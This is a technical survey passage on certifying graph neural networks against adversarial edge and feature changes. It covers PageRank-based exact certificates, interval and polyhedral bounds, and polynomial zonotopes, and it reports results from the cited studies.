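*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) presented the first certificate for GNNs against changed edges. Changed edges are hard to certify in a GCN because they lead to a product of two unknowns, which the paper avoids by certifying PageRank-based networks instead. When the attacker has only local budgets, the certificate finds the exact worst case in polynomial time.

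### From class scores to a random walk

The network is called PPNP, short for personalised propagation of neural predictions. It first runs an ordinary neural network on each node's features separately, which gives every node a score for each class. It uses the graph only in the second step, where each node's final scores are a weighted average of the first-step scores across the whole graph. The weights are the node's personalised PageRank.

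PageRank, which Google introduced to rank web pages, measures how often a random surfer visits each page. In the personalised version for a node $t$, a walker starts at $t$. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\gamma$, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The weight $\pi_t(v)$ is the share of time that the walker spends at node $v$. For all nodes at once, the weights and final scores are

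$$\Pi = (1-\gamma)\big(I-\gamma D^{-1}A\big)^{-1}, \qquad \text{scores} = \Pi H,$$

where row $v$ of $H$ contains the first-stage scores of node $v$, and row $t$ of $\Pi$ contains the weights $\pi_t(v)$. The original PPNP uses the GCN's edge weights, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Bojchevski and Günnemann gave all edges leaving a node the same weight instead, and report similar predictive performance. Their certificate applies to this variant.

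Let $r_v = H_{v,c^*} - H_{v,c}$ be the margin that node $v$ would have from its own features alone. The worst-case margin of the target is then

$$\min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{Q}(G)} \sum_v \tilde\pi_t(v)\, r_v .$$

Changing edges alters the weights $\tilde\pi_t(v)$ but not the numbers $r_v$, so the attacker tries to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the rival class. Website owners face much the same problem when they choose links to raise a page's PageRank, and Bojchevski and Günnemann could build on a decade of work on it.

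The same formula covers label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels through the graph without a neural network. In that case, each labelled node's row of $H$ has a 1 in the column of its class, and all other entries are zero. The formula also covers feature propagation, which spreads the features by PageRank and then applies a linear classifier.

### One improvement step

This network needs a slightly different example, because the neighbours in the three-neighbour example are identical and deleting one leaves their average unchanged. Node $t$ has edges to $a$ and $b$, while $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have a single edge, to $t$. The margins $r$ are 1 at $t$, 5 at $a$, −3 at $b$ and −5 at $c$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the walker spends two thirds of the time at $t$ and one sixth at each of $a$ and $b$, so the margin of $t$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{3}{6} = 1$. The attacker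 can delete $t \to a$ or add $t \to c$, but not both.

Policy iteration is a standard method for making the best choice at each state of a random process. It first calculates $x_v$, the total of the $r$ values that a walker at $v$ can expect to collect before the next jump back:

$$x_v = r_v + \gamma \cdot (\text{average of } x \text{ over the nodes that } v \text{ points to}).$$

The margin of $t$ is $(1-\gamma)\,x_t$. In the original graph $x_t = 2$, $x_a = 6$, $x_b = -2$ and $x_c = -4$, and the average over the neighbours of $t$ is 2. The attacker wants to lower this average by deleting edges to nodes above it and adding edges to nodes below it. The method scores each possible change by the node's distance from the average. Deleting $t \to a$ scores $6-2=4$ and adding $t \to c$ scores $2-(-4)=6$, so the method adds $t \to c$.

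It then recalculates $x$ for the new graph and again chooses the best change to the original graph, which may mean undoing its previous choice.

| Current graph | Average at $t$ | Score for deleting $t\to a$ | Score for adding $t\to c$ | Margin of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| With $t\to c$ added | −2/3 | 6 | 4 | 1/3 |
| With $t\to a$ deleted | −10/3 | 8 | 2 | −1/3 |

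In the second round, deletion has the higher score, so the method removes $t \to c$ again and deletes $t \to a$. In the third round it makes the same choice and stops. The worst-case margin is −1/3, so the prediction is not robust.

The first choice was wrong because the scores don't account for how many neighbours will share the change. Adding $c$ spreads a score of 6 over three neighbours, while deleting $a$ leaves the full 4 on one. Policy iteration has to run to the end because it approaches the minimum from above. After the first step the margin was still positive, so a certifier that stopped there would have called a fragile prediction robust. The dual bounds for changed features approach the minimum from below, so they are safe at any point.

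### Why the final graph is the worst one

Let $\mu_v$ be the average of $x$ over the current neighbours of $v$. The changes with the highest positive scores minimise the sum of $x_j - \mu_v$ over the neighbours $j$ of $v$ within the local budget. This sum is zero for the current neighbours. A set of neighbours has an average below $\mu_v$ exactly when its sum is negative, so these changes lower the average unless no allowed set has a lower one.

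When the method stops, this holds at every node. Let $\tilde P$ be the matrix of edge probabilities in any other allowed graph. Then

$$x \;\le\; r + \gamma \tilde P x \;\le\; r + \gamma \tilde P r + \gamma^2 \tilde P^2 x \;\le\; \dots$$

at every node, where each step substitutes the first inequality into itself. The right-hand side converges to the values of $x$ in the other graph, so no allowed graph gives a lower value at any node. The proof needs no relaxation, which is why the certificate is exact.

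It also shows that the same graph is the worst case for every target node, so the certifier runs policy iteration once for each ordered pair of classes rather than once for each node. For Cora-ML, which has seven classes, 42 runs cover all 2,810 nodes.

Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, proved that the PageRank problem can be solved in polynomial time if no constraint links the choices at different nodes. They also gave an iterative method whose error shrinks at a rate that depends only on the damping factor. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers (2011), in *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank*, proved polynomial bounds on the number of steps policy iteration needs in particular cases and, based on extensive numerical tests, conjectured one for the whole problem. Bojchevski and Günnemann drew on both papers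 to argue that, with a fixed damping factor, the number of steps does not depend on the size of the graph.

The local budget counts only edges that leave a node, and $i \to j$ and $j \to i$ are separate edges. In an undirected graph the two must change together, so the certificate becomes a relaxation that is still sound but no longer exact.

### What a global budget changes

With a global budget, a change at one node leaves the attacker fewer changes to make at others, so the choices are no longer independent. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that this makes the general PageRank problem hard, because it now includes the link-building problem of choosing which $k$ pages should link to a given page to raise its PageRank the most. Link building is W[1]-hard, so every known exact method, and probably every possible one, becomes impractical as $k$ grows. No approximation scheme can get arbitrarily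 close to the optimum in time polynomial in both the size of the graph and the accuracy required, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

They therefore settled for a lower bound on the margin. They put a switch on each fragile edge. A walker that picks the edge $i \to j$ continues to $j$ if the switch is on, and otherwise returns to $i$ and picks again. A correction cancels the extra $r_i$ from the return. The attacker makes one on-or-off choice per fragile edge, instead of choosing among all subsets of edges at each node.

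Without a global budget, this is a linear program whose variables describe how often the walker uses each edge. The walker uses all the edges leaving a node equally often, so the traffic on the changed edges there is proportional to their number, which makes the local budget a linear constraint. Traffic per edge differs between nodes, so counting changed edges across the whole graph needs extra variables. Multiplying these variables by the traffic makes the problem quadratic and non-convex.

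Bojchevski and Günnemann relaxed these products, and all the extra variables disappeared, leaving a single linear constraint. If the attacker changes $k_i$ edges at node $i$, it reads

$$\sum_i k_i\,\frac{y_i}{\bar y_i} \le B,$$

where $B$ is the global budget, $y_i$ is how often the walker visits node $i$, and $\bar y_i$ is an upper bound on $y_i$. A change costs the full price of 1 only if the walker visits the node as often as the upper bound allows. If the walker visits half as often, the price is also half, and a budget of 5 buys ten changes at such nodes. The relaxed attacker can also leave a switch partly on.

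Tighter $\bar y_i$ therefore give a tighter bound, and policy iteration can find good ones with one extra run per node. Each run finds the graph in which the walker visits that node most often. The certifier then solves a linear program for each target and each rival class. As with other relaxations, some predictions may remain undecided.

### Certified ratios and running times

With local budgets only, policy iteration needed a few steps and a few seconds for 10,000 fragile edges, on a machine with 20 processor cores. It also took seconds on random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes. The time for the global version grew linearly with the number of edges, but the certifier has to repeat the work for each target, so Bojchevski and Günnemann tested it on 150 nodes instead of the whole test set. Allowing added edges takes much more computation because so many edges could be added, and Bojchevski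 and colleagues later reported a run of more than 12 hours.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*, used the exact version against an attacker who could add or delete edges. A node with $d$ edges had a local budget of $d-6$, or zero if that was negative, and there was no global budget. The certified ratio was 48% on Citeseer, 27% on a sample of Reddit posts, and only 13% on Cora-ML. Because the method is exact, every node it did not certify can be attacked successfully under this threat model. The average node in both citation graphs has fewer than six edges, so the attacker could not change the outgoing edges of many of the nodes that failed, and instead changed those of better-connected nodes further along the walk.

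Bojchevski and Günnemann certified many more nodes when the attacker could only delete edges. Part of the reason may be that they protected a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that keeps the whole graph connected. A spanning tree of Citeseer's 2,110 nodes has 2,109 edges, and the graph has only 3,668, so more than half of the edges were protected. A real attacker might well delete some of them. In tests that added a global budget to the local ones, the relaxed bound certified more nodes than the exact method did with local budgets alone. The bound was therefore tight enough to benefit from the extra limit on the attacker, though Hojny and colleagues describe the guarantees with a global budget as looser.

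Lowering the damping factor $\gamma$ from its usual 0.85 made predictions considerably more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. The walker spends at least a share $1-\gamma$ of its time at the target node, where edge changes cannot affect the score. At 0.85, the node's own features have a guaranteed weight of only 15%.

### Robust training

Training on the exact worst case is simple for this network. Once policy iteration has found the worst graph, the margin is a weighted sum of the first-stage scores, and its gradient with respect to each score is a PageRank weight with a plus or minus sign. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried cross-entropy on the worst-case margins, and ordinary cross-entropy plus a hinge loss, the two kinds of loss that Zügner and Günnemann had compared for changed features. On labelled nodes alone, and with an attacker who could only delete edges, this training raised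 the share of certified nodes by around 13%. On Citeseer, the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge loss.

Tao and colleagues got less encouraging results with the same two losses. They were testing them as rivals to their own method, which leaves the network alone and protects selected node pairs from change. These are their certified ratios against the attacker who can add and delete edges:

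| Graph | Ordinary training | Robust cross-entropy | Robust hinge loss | 1% of node pairs protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 48% | 54% | 52% | 63% |
| Cora-ML | 13% | 13% | 16% | 26% |
| Reddit sample | 27% | 38% | 37% | 40% |

Robust training also lowered accuracy on the clean graphs, by 1 to 3 percentage points on the citation graphs and about 4 on Reddit. Protecting node pairs does not lower accuracy, but 1% of the pairs in Cora-ML is about 79,000, roughly ten times the number of edges in the graph. Protection looks more practical against deletions, where protecting 5% of the edges raised the number of robust nodes by 12% on Citeseer, 42% on Cora-ML and 65% on Reddit.

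### Which networks qualify

The exact method works only if the final scores are linear in PageRank and the first-stage scores do not depend on the edges. An ordinary GCN with several layers meets neither condition because it applies its ReLUs after combining each node's neighbours. The $r$ values in the random walk would then change whenever the attacker changed the route. The certificate also assumes fixed features, and Bojchevski and Günnemann left joint changes to features and edges for future work.

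Later extensions have widened the threat model more than the class of networks. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* counts adding and deleting an edge equally against the attacker's budget, but a spammer may find it easy to create links and hard to remove other people's. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) lets the two count differently. Choosing the best changes at a node then becomes a knapsack problem (picking the most valuable items that fit a budget), which dynamic programming solves inside each step of policy iteration. The network must still be linear in PageRank. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers GCNs, but its attacker corrupts training labels and cannot change edges. For changed edges in ordinary message-passing networks, Hojny and colleagues use mixed-integer search, which handles local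 and global budgets together but has no polynomial bound on its running time.

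## Interval and polyhedral bounds

The dual certificate for changed features requires lower and upper bounds on the input of each hidden unit before it can relax the ReLUs. Interval certifiers only propagate such bounds through the network to the class scores. They are fast and simple, and they can handle changed features, changed edges or both. They use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a whole set of possible inputs at once.

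### From input ranges to score ranges

Suppose each entry of a node's vector lies between a lower bound in the vector $l$ and an upper bound in the vector $u$. To find the lowest possible output of a weight layer, the certifier combines positive weights with lower bounds and negative weights with upper bounds. If $W^+$ and $W^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight matrix, the new bounds are

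$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

For example, multiplying an input between 1 and 3 by a weight of −2 gives an output between −6 and −2. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the certifier applies it to both bounds.

The aggregation rule depends on what the attacker can change. If only features can change, the edge weights of a GCN are fixed and never negative, so the certifier aggregates the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. If edges can change, a neighbour connected by a fragile edge contributes either its value or nothing, so its contribution to a sum lies between $\min(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on that value.

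A prediction is robust if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. One forward pass, with each number replaced by a lower and an upper bound, computes these score bounds for all nodes and classes. Hojny and colleagues computed bounds of this kind in about 0.005 seconds per problem.

### Lost dependencies

In the three-neighbour example, a certifier that ignores the budget allows the number of remaining edges $n$ to range from 0 to 3. A certifier that uses the budget restricts $n$ to at least 2 if one deletion is allowed, and to at least 1 if two are allowed.

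| Deletions allowed | $n$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Interval bound on margin | True worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ignored | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The method certifies nothing without the budget. With the budget, it certifies the prediction against one deletion but leaves two deletions undecided, although the prediction is robust to them. Every range in the last row is exact, so the error comes from subtracting the highest rival score, $3 + 0.5$, from the lowest score of the predicted class, 2. $h_1$ falls to 2 only if the attacker deletes two edges, while $h_2$ stays at 3 only if the attacker deletes none. Intervals do not record that both units depend on the same edges.

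When both classes use the same hidden unit, the certifier can easily avoid some of this loss by subtracting one class's weight from the other's before applying the unit's range. The 2020 verifier by Liu, Peng and colleagues does this. The subtraction would not help in the three-neighbour example, where each class uses a different unit.

In deeper networks, the bounds can also count the same budget several times. With a global budget of two deletions, each node's range must allow for the loss of two edges. If the target has ten neighbours, the next layer combines ten ranges that together allow for twenty deletions.

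### Rules that count the budget

For sum aggregation, Hojny and colleagues start from the original neighbours and then make the most damaging changes that the budget allows. Let $l_u$ be the lowest contribution that node $u$ can make to node $v$ after multiplication by the weights, and let $s$ be the number of edge changes allowed at $v$. The lower bound is

$$b + \sum_{u \in N(v)} l_u + \min_{|S| \le s} \sum_{u \in S} \Delta_u, \qquad \Delta_u = \begin{cases} -l_u & \text{if } u \text{ is a neighbour now,} \\ \phantom{-}l_u & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

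Sorting the $\Delta_u$ and taking up to $s$ of the most negative ones gives the minimum, and the upper bound is computed the same way. In the paper's toy example, a node in a six-node graph can have three changed edges, and the rule tightens its range from $[-9, 9]$ to $[-4, 9]$. The upper bound stays at 9 because three changes are enough to reach it.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska derived the corresponding rules for max and mean. Adding a neighbour cannot lower a maximum, so the lower bound for max only needs to consider deletions. The rule removes the $s$ deletable neighbours with the highest lower bounds and takes the highest lower bound among the rest. For the upper bound, one addition is enough to include the largest available value. If no neighbours remain, the result is 0.

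The mean is harder to bound because each change also alters the number of neighbours to divide by. The rule therefore fixes the number of deletions and the number of additions, which fixes the divisor, and then sorts the neighbours to pick the best ones for those numbers. It repeats this for every split of the budget and keeps the most extreme result. A budget of $s$ has at most $(s+1)^2$ splits, and a faster search avoids trying them all.

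Their numerical example has five possible neighbours and a budget of one change. Neighbour A, with a value between 0 and 1, is always present. The attacker can delete B (2 to 3) or C (3 to 5), or add D (−3 to 4) or E (−2 to 2). The table gives their ranges for max and mean, and the result of applying the sum rule to the same numbers.

| Aggregation | Budget ignored | One change allowed |
|---|---|---|
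| Sum | −5 to 15 | 2 to 13 |
| Max | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

The gain for max is partly due to a loose initial bound. Since A is always present, the maximum is at least 0 whatever the budget, so a slightly more careful rule would have raised the bound from −3 to 0. The budget accounts for the rest of the improvement, from 0 to 2.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska proved that their bounds are tight for a single aggregation, meaning that some allowed choice of neighbours reaches each one exactly. That says little about several layers in a row. They measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds in three-layer networks when the attacker could delete just one edge:

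| Graph | Aggregation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 3, budget ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Sum | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.9 | 104.7 |
| Cora | Max | 0.57 | 5.25 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| Cora | Mean | 0.42 | 4.17 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Yelp | Sum | 1.80 | 28.8 | 712 | 7,880 |
| Yelp | Mean | 0.09 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 34.6 |

On Cora, the gap between the bounds grows roughly tenfold with each layer. Accounting for the budget narrows the final gap by 12% for sum aggregation and 37% for mean aggregation. On the fraud dataset Yelp, it narrows the gap for sum aggregation by 91%. Even so, with a gap of 712 in the final scores, the bounds are unlikely to certify anything directly. Both papers use their bounds to narrow the range an exact solver must search, which helps even when the bounds are loose.

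### Multiplying before aggregating

A network with sum or mean aggregation gives the same output whether it multiplies the neighbours' vectors by the weights before or after aggregating them, but the order can change the interval bounds. Suppose a node has a single neighbour with the vector $(1, 1)$, the attacker may delete the edge between them, and a hidden unit has weights 1 and −1. The unit receives 0 whether or not the edge is present. Multiplying first gives the exact bound $[0, 0]$, while aggregating first gives $[0, 1]$ for each coordinate and therefore $[-1, 1]$ for the unit.

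If the certifier aggregates first, each coordinate of the sum lies between 0 and 1, and applying the weights gives a range from −1 to 1. Reaching either extreme would require the neighbour to be present in one coordinate and absent in the other. If the certifier multiplies by the weights first, the neighbour contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ when the edge is present and 0 when it is absent, so the range is just 0. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* proves that multiplying first never gives a looser bound for sums or means. Multiplying first does not work for max aggregation, where the two orders give different outputs.

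Reordering can also save work, because the certifier can multiply a node's vector once and reuse the result for all of its neighbours. The same paper tested this in its exact solver, RobLight, on four-layer networks with a budget of 10. Without reordering, the average time on Cora with sum aggregation rose from 2 to 21 milliseconds, mostly because each step of the search took longer. Removing the budget-aware rules made almost no difference, but this test left them little to tighten. Nodes in Cora have two incoming edges on average, so a budget of 10 lets the attacker delete every incoming edge of most nodes.

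### An interval verifier for changed features

The 2020 verifier by Liu, Peng and colleagues certifies GCNs against changes to binary features. It starts its intervals at the output of the first layer, before the ReLU. Intervals starting at the input would be useless because the attacker might flip any given feature, so every feature would range from 0 to 1 and the bounds would cover all possible inputs. As in the dual method, the verifier sorts the possible changes to the first-layer output and adds the largest increases or decreases that a budget of $q$ flips allows. In the paper's example, one flip can raise a value of 0.1 by at most 0.2 or lower it by at most 0.6, which gives the range −0.5 to 0.3.

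The verifier handles the remaining layers with interval arithmetic instead of the dual method's linear relaxation. A faster version multiplies the largest change by $q$ instead of sorting the changes and adding the $q$ largest. If $q = 2$ and the two largest decreases were 0.6 and 0.3, it would allow a total decrease of 1.2 instead of 0.9.

Liu, Peng and colleagues compared both versions with the dual method on one graphics card, using GCNs with eight units in the first hidden layer. Each cell gives the average certified radius and the average time to certify all nodes in the graph at one budget.

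| Graph | Dual | Interval, sorted | Interval, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.8 (24 s) | 7.3 (under 1 s) | 6.3 (under 1 s) |
| Citeseer | 6.8 (17 s) | 3.8 (1 s) | 3.4 (under 1 s) |
| PubMed | 9.7 (90 s) | 5.8 (6 s) | 5.1 (1 s) |

The interval verifier was at least 15 times faster than the dual method, and its running time stayed nearly constant as the budget grew. However, it lost around half of the certified radius, which the paper attributes to treating each hidden unit independently. At small budgets, the two methods certified almost the same number of nodes. For a single audit of a trained network, the extra speed doesn't justify the smaller radius, because the dual method needed only about 8 milliseconds per node on Cora-ML. The speed is more valuable in a search or other procedure that computes bounds thousands of times.

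### Keeping linear expressions

Chen and colleagues addressed the lost dependencies. For each hidden value, their polyhedral certifier stores a lower and an upper bound, each a linear expression in the input features. Such inequalities describe a polyhedron, which gives the certifier its name. It stores only one bound of each kind per value because keeping every inequality could make their number grow exponentially with depth.

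The three-neighbour example shows the advantage. Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be the neighbours' features, and let the attacker set two of them to 0. Both ReLU inputs stay positive, so the certifier knows that $h_1 = 2(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ and $h_2 = x_1+x_2+x_3$. It subtracts these expressions before it considers any attack:

$$h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 0.5.$$

With two features at 0, the margin is 0.5, the exact answer. Plain intervals gave −1.5.

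The paper gives an example of a robust prediction that intervals fail to certify, but the failure is avoidable. The two class scores range from 1 to 2 and from 1.5 to 3, so comparing them only proves a margin of at least −0.5. However, one hidden unit has the same weight in both scores. If the certifier subtracts the weights first, as the 2020 verifier does, that unit cancels and intervals also prove a margin of at least 0.5.

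The expressions stay exact through weights and aggregation if the edges are fixed. Only an undecided ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive, adds slack. The certifier gets the input's range from interval arithmetic and uses the top side of the ReLU triangle as the upper line. The lower line is $h = \lambda x$, with $\lambda$ chosen to minimize the area between the two lines. Chen and colleagues proved that the best $\lambda$ is 1 if the upper end of the range is at least as far from zero as the lower end, and 0 otherwise.

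For an input between −1 and 3, this gives $\lambda = 1$ and an area of 2, while the dual method's default slope of 0.75 gives an area of 3. Which slope gives the better bound for a prediction depends on where the worst attack puts the inputs, so the smaller area is not always better. At an input of 3, the line with $\lambda = 1$ touches the ReLU curve and the default line is 0.75 below it, but at −1 the default line is closer.

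After tracing the margin back to the input features, the certifier finds the most damaging flips within the budgets by sorting, as the dual method does. For a GCN with one hidden layer, the two lower bounds certify similar numbers of nodes, as expected, since they differ mainly in the slopes of their lower lines. The chosen flips again serve as a candidate attack, and the share of nodes for which that attack fails is an upper bound on the share that are robust.

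### The polyhedral certifier in tests

Chen and colleagues tested the certifiers on networks that Zügner and Günnemann had trained, with a local budget equal to 1% of the number of features. The table gives the percentage of nodes each method certified. The faster polyhedral version takes its ReLU ranges from the interval verifier's shortcut.

| Graph | Global budget | Interval | Dual | Polyhedral | Polyhedral, faster version |
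|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Cora-ML | 10 | 13.7 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
| Cora-ML | 20 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 19.6 |
| Citeseer | 1 | 75.8 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Citeseer | 10 | 2.1 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 18.7 |
| PubMed | 1 | 73.7 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| PubMed | 10 | 2.2 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 9.2 |

Interval bounds perform poorly at a budget of 10, although these figures may be somewhat pessimistic because Chen and colleagues describe the interval test without the early subtraction of weights. They call their own polyhedral method the tightest, but it leads the dual method by at most 0.7 percentage points in these results. The polyhedral and dual methods each certify some nodes that the other misses, so accepting a certificate from either would certify slightly more nodes than using the polyhedral method alone.

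They measured tightness from both sides by adding up the share of undecided nodes over global budgets up to 50. Dividing their totals by 50 gives an average of about 9% undecided on Cora-ML, 4% on Citeseer and 12% on PubMed for the polyhedral method, and nearly the same for the dual method. They also found a fault in the original dual code that had made its upper bounds too loose. Before they fixed it, the dual method left about 12%, 7% and 19% undecided, so the fix improved the results much more than the change of method did.

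The difference in speed is clearer. On a single graphics card, the polyhedral certifier was faster than the dual method, and its running time hardly changed with the budget, while the dual method's jumped at a budget of around 10. Going from Citeseer to the much larger PubMed graph made the polyhedral method about three times slower and the dual method more than six times slower. Plain intervals were faster than both. Chen and colleagues attribute the polyhedral method's speed to the interval bounds on the ReLU inputs and a parallel implementation that processes nodes in batches and loads a neighbour's features only when needed. Part of its advantage over the dual method therefore comes from engineering that the dual method could probably adopt too.

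With linear expressions, the certifier can also hold some features fixed and compute separate bounds for attackers who only add words to papers and attackers who only remove them. The dual implementation in these tests did not separate the two. When Chen and colleagues used the single-node results to certify all nodes against one shared attack, the polyhedral bounds proved more nodes robust in most cases, especially against removals.

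Training on the polyhedral bound did not produce more robust networks than training on the dual bound. Chen and colleagues used the faster polyhedral bound for training, because sorting at every step would have been too slow. With a hinge loss on labelled and unlabelled nodes, the share of certified nodes at a budget of 12 rose from 61% to 91% on Cora-ML and from 26% to 78% on Citeseer, with accuracy almost unchanged. Training on the dual bound gave 92% and 78%. In three of twelve comparisons, the dual method produced clearly more robust networks, and the other nine were about even. Chen and colleagues suspect that the slope of the lower line is the cause. Where $\lambda$ is 0, the lower bound on a unit's output is constant, so it provides no training signal for improving it. The dual method's default slope is always above 0 for an undecided unit.

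These expressions are hard to extend to changed edges. Hojny and colleagues point out that such methods need each layer to be linear in the previous one, and changed edges bring back the products of unknowns that complicated the dual bounds. A certifier can replace each product with a range, which loses the dependency again, or use sets that keep the products, such as polynomial zonotopes.

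## Polynomial zonotopes

When a message crosses two uncertain edges in a row, a certifier has to multiply two unknowns, and neither linear constraints nor intervals preserve how the product depends on each of them. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, keep these products by writing the values in the network as polynomials in the uncertain inputs. They can therefore certify a GCN when both features and edges are uncertain, which Bojchevski and Günnemann had left for future work. The method handles several rounds of message passing and any activation function that acts on one number at a time. It also keeps the GCN's original edge weights, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which the PageRank certificate and the certificate for whole graphs by Jin and colleagues replaced with simpler ones. The guarantee is deterministic. Ladner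 and colleagues reject randomized smoothing for uses such as power grids and self-driving cars because, in their view, it gives no formal guarantee.

In this threat model, the user names a set of uncertain edges, and the attacker can include or leave out any combination of them, with no budget. So $m$ uncertain edges give $2^m$ possible graphs. Each feature can vary within a range, and all can change at once. In a power grid, for example, an attacker who controls part of the infrastructure could cut the lines there but no others.

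### Zonotopes and shared factors

A zonotope is the set of all points

$$c + a_1 g_1 + \dots + a_p g_p, \qquad a_i \in [-1,1].$$

The point $c$ is the centre, the vectors $g_i$ are the generators, and the numbers $a_i$ are the factors. Each generator adds a line segment to the shape. In two dimensions, two generators in different directions give a parallelogram and three give a hexagon.

In the three-neighbour example, suppose that the first two edges are uncertain and the third is always present. Each uncertain edge gets a weight between 0 and 1, written as $(1+a_i)/2$, so $a_i=-1$ means that the edge is absent and $a_i=1$ that it is present. The sum of the neighbours' features is then $2 + (a_1+a_2)/2$. It never falls below 1, so both ReLU inputs stay positive, and the hidden values are

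$$h_1 = 4 + a_1 + a_2, \qquad h_2 = 2 + \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}.$$

These pairs form a line segment from $(2,1)$ to $(6,3)$. Interval bounds would replace the segment with a whole rectangle. The margin is

$$h_1 - h_2 - 0.5 = 1.5 + \frac{a_1+a_2}{2},$$

which lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so the prediction is robust. Intervals give −1.5 to 4.5 and prove nothing. The factor $a_1$ appears in both hidden values because both depend on the first edge, and the subtraction cancels part of it. Each factor has an identifier, so the certifier can recognise it wherever it turns up again.

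With only one round of messages, an ordinary zonotope is enough, and the linear expressions of the polyhedral certifier would do equally well. With a second round, factors start to multiply each other. If a message with value 1 crosses both uncertain edges in turn, it arrives as

$$\frac{1+a_1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+a_2}{2} = \frac{1 + a_1 + a_2 + a_1a_2}{4}.$$

A polynomial zonotope can store this expression as it stands, because it allows generators to have products and powers of factors in front of them:

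$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k a_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j b_j\, g'_j, \qquad a_k, b_j \in [-1,1].$$

The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. Each $b_j$ is an independent factor, which appears in only one term and never multiplies another factor. The expression for the chain is exact at every pair of weights, so it avoids the slack of linear constraints. Powers appear when a message crosses the same edge twice, for instance from the target to a neighbour and back. Because of these terms, a polynomial zonotope can have curved sides and need not be convex.

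### From uncertain edges to class scores

Ladner and colleagues extend polynomial zonotopes from vectors to matrices. The calculation starts with the matrix $A$, which has one generator for each uncertain edge. Each uncertain feature also has its own factor $a$, which ranges from $-1$ to $1$, so a feature between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes $1+0.1a$. The method then computes the degree of each node exactly, as a sum of edge weights.

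The difficulty comes with the inverse square root of the degree, since $1/\sqrt{x}$ is not a polynomial. The method fits a line $sx+t$ to the curve over the range of possible degrees and calculates the largest gap between the two. The largest gap must be at one end of the range or at

$$x = \sqrt[3]{\Big(\frac{1}{2s}\Big)^2},$$

where the line and the curve have the same slope. An extra generator then covers the gap. For a node whose degree is between 2 and 4, the best line stays within about 0.013 of the curve. For a degree between 20 and 22, the error is only about 0.0001, so the approximation is much better for nodes with many neighbours. Polynomials of higher degree fit more closely but add generators. In one example in the paper, the error falls from 0.024 with a straight line to 0.006 with a quadratic and 0.001 with a cubic.

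Next, the method multiplies three uncertain matrices to get the normalised edge weights:

$$\hat A = D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}.$$

This step adds no error, because the product of two polynomials is another polynomial. The degrees and the edges also share factors, so the result records how deleting one edge changes the weights of the others. Ladner and colleagues show this on a triangle graph in which the edge between nodes 1 and 3 is uncertain. Deleting that edge lowers its weight from 1/3 to 0 and raises the weight between nodes 1 and 2 from 1/3 to about 0.41. The computed set of possible weight pairs is a thin, slightly bent strip around these two cases. Interval arithmetic gives a much larger set, and its intervals then grow so quickly that the paper omits them from its plots of later layers because they would make the other sets barely visible.

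In each layer, the method multiplies $\hat A$ by the node vectors and the trained weights, again exactly. It approximates the activation functions the same way as the inverse square root. For each hidden unit, it finds the range of inputs, fits a polynomial, bounds the error and adds a generator to cover it. If the edges are fixed and only the features vary, this approximation is the only source of error in the graph layers.

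### Testing the output set

When the scores are polynomials in the factors, the margin is too, and the prediction is robust if the margin stays positive for all factors between −1 and 1. Checking this exactly is hard. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* that finding the margin's minimum is NP-hard even if every term is a product of two factors. A solver for this problem could also find the fewest edges to delete from a graph so that its nodes split into two groups with no edges inside either, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

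The standard test encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one by replacing each product with a new, independent factor. This loses some of the dependencies that the polynomial zonotope preserves. For the chain of two edges, the true value lies between 0 and 1, but if an independent factor replaces $a_1a_2$, the lower bound falls to −0.5. Plain intervals happen to be exact for this product. If the test fails, the certifier can halve a factor's range and test each half separately, which raises the lower bound in the chain example to −0.25. Huang and colleagues warn that the error of such an enclosure has no upper limit and that splitting can increase it. In one of their plots, the computed outline was still far from the true one after an hour of splitting.

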